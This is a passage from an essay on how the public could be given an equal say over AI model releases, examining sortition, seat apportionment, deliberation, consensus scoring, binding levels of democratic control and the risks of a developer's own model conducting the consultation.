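| OpenAI's grants | People the teams recruited, at least 500 per team | Many people with little internet access | Mainly a model's behaviour | No |
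| Meta's two forums on AI | People from a few chosen countries | Everyone in other countries | Chatbots' behaviour and data retention | No |
| Anthropic's interviews | Anyone with a Claude account | People who don't use Claude | Hopes and fears about AI | No |

None of the four asked the public whether to release a model. Yet when OpenAI announced its grants, it wrote that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Three years later, it released Astra without asking the public.

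In a public process, someone has to choose the participants, inform them, let them deliberate, combine their views and act on the result. People can lose their equal say at any of these five steps.

### Choosing who takes part

Eight billion people cannot hold one discussion, so an equal say usually has to mean an equal chance of taking part. Organisers can provide this by drawing participants by lot, which political theorists call sortition. If they drew 1,000 people from the whole world, everyone would have the same chance of being chosen, about one in eight million, though almost everyone would end up with no influence on the result.

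Anthropic's 2023 exercise tried to represent the United States. The organisers matched their sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues expected this to introduce little bias, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. However, about four in ten had not, and a faulty model can harm them too.

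The interviews reached far more people but represented the world less well. About 23,000 of the interviewees (29 per cent) lived in North America, which has roughly one in twenty of the world's people. About 2,000 (2.5 per cent) lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about one in seven. The nurse in Nairobi could have taken part only if she already had an account with Anthropic.

Users and non-users hold different views about AI, so surveying more users does not make up for leaving non-users out. In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026), a survey of 51,993 Americans that included non-users, 70 per cent of people who did not use AI worried that it would take jobs, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it at work every day. Some of OpenAI's grant teams also found that people they had recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI.

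Most of the grant teams struggled to reach people without good internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, also had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition works less well in those languages.

A random lottery can miss the people with the most to lose. Suppose one person in a thousand depends on a medical device that a new model could disable. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 people includes none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. OpenAI suggested something similar to reserved places for questions that involve minorities. Organisers could reserve places for people who depend on the device, but would first have to identify them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that the people affected by a general-purpose model keep changing as new uses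 are found for it, so no list drawn up before release will be complete.

### Seats by population or by country

A worldwide process also has to divide its places among countries. Suppose there are only three, with these invented numbers:

| Country | Population | Share in favour of release | Seats by population | One seat per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 60% | 90 | 1 |
| B | 90 million | 20% | 9 | 1 |
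| C | 10 million | 30% | 1 | 1 |

If seats follow population and the members vote as their compatriots would, release wins by about 56 to 44. If each country has one delegate, who votes with that country's majority, delay wins by two to one. Under the second rule, a seat represents 10 million people in C and 900 million in A, so a resident of C has 90 times the influence of a resident of A. The 360 million people in A who want delay also have no delegate who will vote for it.

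Anyone who starts from the equality of persons should therefore prefer seats by population. The best argument for country seats is that people share laws, languages and hospitals with their compatriots, so a release might do serious harm in C that nobody in A would notice. That is a reason to make sure C is heard, and to take its larger stake into account if it has one, but not to give people more votes because they live in a small country.

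Anthropic's American survey separated the number of people surveyed in each state from the weight their answers received. The company aimed for about 1,000 respondents in most states, whatever their size, and then weighted the answers by population. If organisers surveyed 1,000 people in each of the three countries and weighted the results by 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, support for release would again be 56 per cent, but they would have heard from 1,000 people in C instead of one.

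This is harder in an assembly, where members influence one another by talking. A third of the members would come from C, and they could do a third of the talking even though their votes counted for 1 per cent. That might be fair if people in large countries know little about life in C, but organisers should make that choice openly rather than let the sampling method decide it.

### Informing people and letting them deliberate

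An equal vote is worth little to someone who doesn't understand the question. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, participants read instructions and answers to common questions, and saw 21 sample statements, seven of which drew on the rules Anthropic already used. They voted on one another's statements through Polis, an online platform, without any discussion, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discussion might have produced more considered views, and that examples of how a model behaves would have helped people see what an abstract rule means in practice.

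Participants deciding on a release would need much more evidence, and most of it would come from the company that wanted to release the model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that a citizens' assembly needs experts who disagree with one another, because a single group of experts could capture it. The outside organisations that now assess OpenAI's models could testify, as could security staff from hospitals that run the vulnerable software.

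Meta's forums did let people talk, but discussion can introduce its own inequalities. Someone who argues for a living has an advantage over someone who has never spoken in a meeting. Cohen and Suzor warn that deliberation can favour people who speak in the expected way, and that a group that prizes consensus may hide that some members have given up objecting. A good facilitator can invite quiet members to speak, but cannot make everyone equally persuasive.

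Many of OpenAI's teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A single consultation may therefore record opinions that soon change. In one project, support for regularly updating the rules averaged 85 per cent among participants. Regular updates work for a chatbot's rules, but a release may be impossible to undo, so it would make more sense to give people time to think and ask them again before the decision.

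Whoever chooses the question also limits the possible answers. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that companies usually consult the public quickly and on narrow matters, and they note that a company can leave out whatever threatens its commercial aims. In the 2023 exercise on training rules for Anthropic's model, the organisers removed a suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because training a model on a written rule would not enable it to do so. This was reasonable given the exercise's purpose, but the same test would also have required them to remove a statement that Anthropic should not release the model at all.

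### Combining people's views

The 1,002 participants in the 2023 exercise wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, the organisers had 275 left. They chose among these as follows:

1. Software sorted the participants into groups whose members tended to vote alike. It found two groups, one almost twice as large as the other.
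2. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. They called this score group-aware consensus.
3. They kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing rules. This put the cut-off at about 0.72.

If 90 per cent of each group accepts a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and passes. If 98 per cent of the larger group but only 70 per cent of the smaller group accepts it, it scores 0.69 and fails, even though about 88 per cent of all participants accept it.

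*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. That is true, but the test is much stricter than a simple majority and gives the smaller group some protection. The test also gives individual votes unequal weight. If both groups support a statement at similar rates, one changed vote in the smaller group moves the score almost twice as much as one in the larger group.

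The protection works only for minorities large enough to form a group of their own. Suppose one participant in ten is disabled, the disabled participants are spread evenly across both groups, and all of them reject a rule that everyone else accepts. The rule still scores 0.81 and passes. One of OpenAI's teams met a similar problem. In each of its sessions, a few people strongly objected to stopping AI assistants from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

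The same team had more success when it looked for policies that opposing groups could agree on. Each of its guidelines won more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. Another team let people spread voting tokens over several statements to show how much they cared about each. Participants considered a method fairer and more democratic if it recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

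Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their rules, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. These results are encouraging, but nobody directly measured how closely the model followed the rules.

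The method would be less useful for deciding on a release. Huang and colleagues did not ask people what to do when principles conflict, and left the model to settle such cases. Nearly everyone might agree that a developer should protect hospitals from attack and help sick people get new treatments sooner. But the decision to release a model that does both good and harm depends on how much each aim matters, which people don't indicate by agreeing with both.

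### Binding the decision-maker

A fair process gives people an equal say only if somebody has to act on the result. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out a scale of six Democracy Levels, which measure how much power an organisation has handed over. Applied to the release of a model, the levels would be:

- **Level 0.** The developer decides alone.
- **Level 1.** A public process advises the developer, which chooses when to ask and what to ask about.
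- **Level 2.** The process produces a specific decision, such as a six-month delay. The developer carries it out unless it amends or vetoes the decision by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- **Level 3.** The decision is binding, provided it is feasible and within the agreed scope.
- **Level 4.** The developer commits itself in advance to holding a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, for example when a model can break into well-protected systems.
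- **Level 5.** Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how to hold such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's forums on AI at level 1. Anthropic later used one of the public's rules to train a model it released, but it was free to ignore all of them. Meta's Oversight Board, a separate body that reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, reaches level 4 because its rulings on those posts bind Meta, but it was not designed to represent the public.

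The scale applies to each kind of decision separately. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might place releases at level 2 and its model's rules at level 4. They think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision affects outsiders, they cannot easily avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. One of their examples is the safety standard that a developer must meet before releasing a more capable model. Astra's release plausibly met all three conditions.

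A higher level is not always better. If the participants are unrepresentative or badly informed, a binding vote commits the developer to a bad decision, and special interests have more reason to manipulate it. So Ovadya and colleagues would also judge the quality of a process before giving it more power.

But a developer can use the same caution to stay at level 1 indefinitely. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, apply a scale that the American planner Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969, which runs from manipulating citizens to giving them control. They find that AI projects usually stop at informing or consulting people. They use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them real power.

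Cohen and Suzor would therefore give outsiders ways to challenge a company whether or not it consults them. People need independent information and the ability to organise, and power within the company has to be divided so that someone inside can act on a complaint. A hospital workers' union, for example, could object to a release on behalf of members who had not been selected by lottery. Some groups are much better organised than others, so this does not give everyone an equal say, but it does give people a remedy when a consultation leaves them out.

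Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants the public to be able to decide whether to use AI at all in a given field, such as child protection. He expects this to happen mostly through states because they can enforce laws, and he thinks states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. That may be realistic, but it leaves the nurse in Nairobi with no say over an American release.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore thinks that the ideal process would be a worldwide series of in-person assemblies, but doubts there is time for it. She proposes three tiers that work at different speeds:

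1. Within months, leading companies' models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. The models then draft an interim statement, which can report disagreements between regions.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A final global assembly can approve, amend or replace everything that came before.

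The result would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. It would not determine whether a particular model could be released, but if it ruled out an ability for AI, a developer that released a model with that ability would at least have to explain why.

The first tier relies on companies because nobody else has their reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta's and Google's assistants have about as many. However, these companies would be using their own products to ask the public about limits on those products.

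### When the developer's own model does the asking

Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the values of 25 leading models with answers to the World Values Survey from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. The models also tended to make the world's moral views look more alike than they are.

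A model with these leanings could distort a consultation even if it interviewed everyone once. Suppose 30 per cent of people in a region oppose AI companions on religious grounds, and the model records their answers as "concern about loneliness". The summary would count each person equally but omit their religious objection.

Outsiders would find such errors hard to detect. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories and picked out representative quotations. Anthropic says its researchers help validate the findings, but few organisations could read 80,508 interviews. Landemore suggests having several models debate the summary, which would leave a record of their disagreements. A few companies would still control all the models, however. Independent readers could also check a random sample of 400 interviews to estimate the share that Claude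 had misclassified to within about five percentage points.

An interviewer can also influence what people say. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewer asked users about their hopes first, which may have made them dwell on the positive. Follow-up questions often led people from wanting to work faster to wanting more time with their families. These questions may have uncovered what people already cared about, or suggested it to them. One student in Japan told the interviewer that even what they had just said did not feel like their own opinion.

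A small influence would be enough to reverse a close vote. If 51 per cent of people oppose a release and 49 per cent support it, the interviewer needs to win over only one opponent in fifty. A single model's bias would push everyone the same way, which is a strong reason not to let a developer's model interview people about that developer's release.

There is still a good case for using these models to ask broader questions. A consultation that uses them can reach people in 70 languages in a single week, including people who would never attend a public meeting. Even a biased consultation may be better than companies deciding alone. People may accept it more readily if humans keep control of the important steps. An OpenAI team found that the public considered a process trustworthy when experts edited AI-drafted policies or when people held the final vote.

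Landemore also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. But the correction took a long time, and in the meantime women lived under laws they had no part in making. The comparison works best if the second and third tiers take place. If money or interest runs out after the first, the companies' interim draft may become permanent.

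### What could count as public buy-in

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition applies to building a superintelligence as well as releasing one. It doesn't specify whose support is needed, or how much.

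Opinion polls could show that buy-in is missing. In Anthropic's American survey, only 15 per cent of people trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. Polls are worse at showing that buy-in exists. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence sounds good may never have heard that it could kill everyone, and her answer may change within a week. A lack of protest proves even less, since many people who would share the risk do not know about it.

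A vote in the US Congress would carry more authority, but only for Americans. The risk is worldwide, so the most convincing evidence would come from a worldwide assembly. Its members would be drawn by lot in proportion to population, and they would hear from scientists on both sides and consider a specific plan. "Strong" might then mean approval by two thirds of all members and by more than half of those from each region. In the three-country example, release would fail both conditions. The regional condition gives each region a veto, and vetoes favour delay, which is what the signatories wanted.

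People who would benefit from superintelligence, such as patients who cannot wait for slower medical research, could ask why a ban doesn't need public support. The usual reply is that people can lift a ban but cannot undo extinction. This justifies starting with a ban, but not letting a small group decide how long it lasts.

Scher and colleagues' own proposal has this problem. Their agreement would ban AI training above a certain scale and be governed by a council whose first members are the United States and China. They keep the council small because no agreement can work without those two countries and a small group can adapt quickly. Neither reason shows that people in other countries have accepted the arrangement. The council could partly answer the objection by committing not to lift the ban until a worldwide assembly approves.

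### Speed, secrecy and competition

Developers have three practical reasons to resist sharing decisions about releases. The first is that public processes are slow. A worldwide assembly could take years, while a leading developer may release several models in one year, and people who need a new model's benefits would have to wait. Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes can become much faster if people invest in them. The assembly could also decide once a year how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a developer must provide, and independent assessors could apply those standards to each release without a new vote. Members would still set the limits, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons says that democratic control in general does not require the public to guide every technical decision.

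Secrecy is harder to deal with. To judge a model like Astra, people would want to know what it can break into, but telling a thousand strangers could help attackers. Most members could decide without those details what chance of a serious attack on hospitals they would accept in return for the benefits. A few members, drawn by lot and sworn to secrecy, could examine the evidence with the assessors. The rest would have to trust those few instead of the developer, whom they have to trust today.

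The third reason is competition, since a company that waits for the public's permission may lose to one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, another country's developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. A vote that binds one company might therefore change who releases a dangerous model first without preventing its release.

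Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic countries say they want to lead in AI to protect democratic values, and that involving the public puts those values into practice. They also think that public processes could help rivals show good intentions and find common ground. They may be right, but this won't reassure a company that expects its rivals to ignore the public. Competition is a better reason to bind all developers at once than to bind none.

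Governments could require companies by law to follow an assembly's decisions. Until they do, a company could sign a promise to follow them that takes effect only once its main rivals have signed the same promise. The company would lose nothing by signing first, but any one of those rivals could block the promise by refusing to sign.
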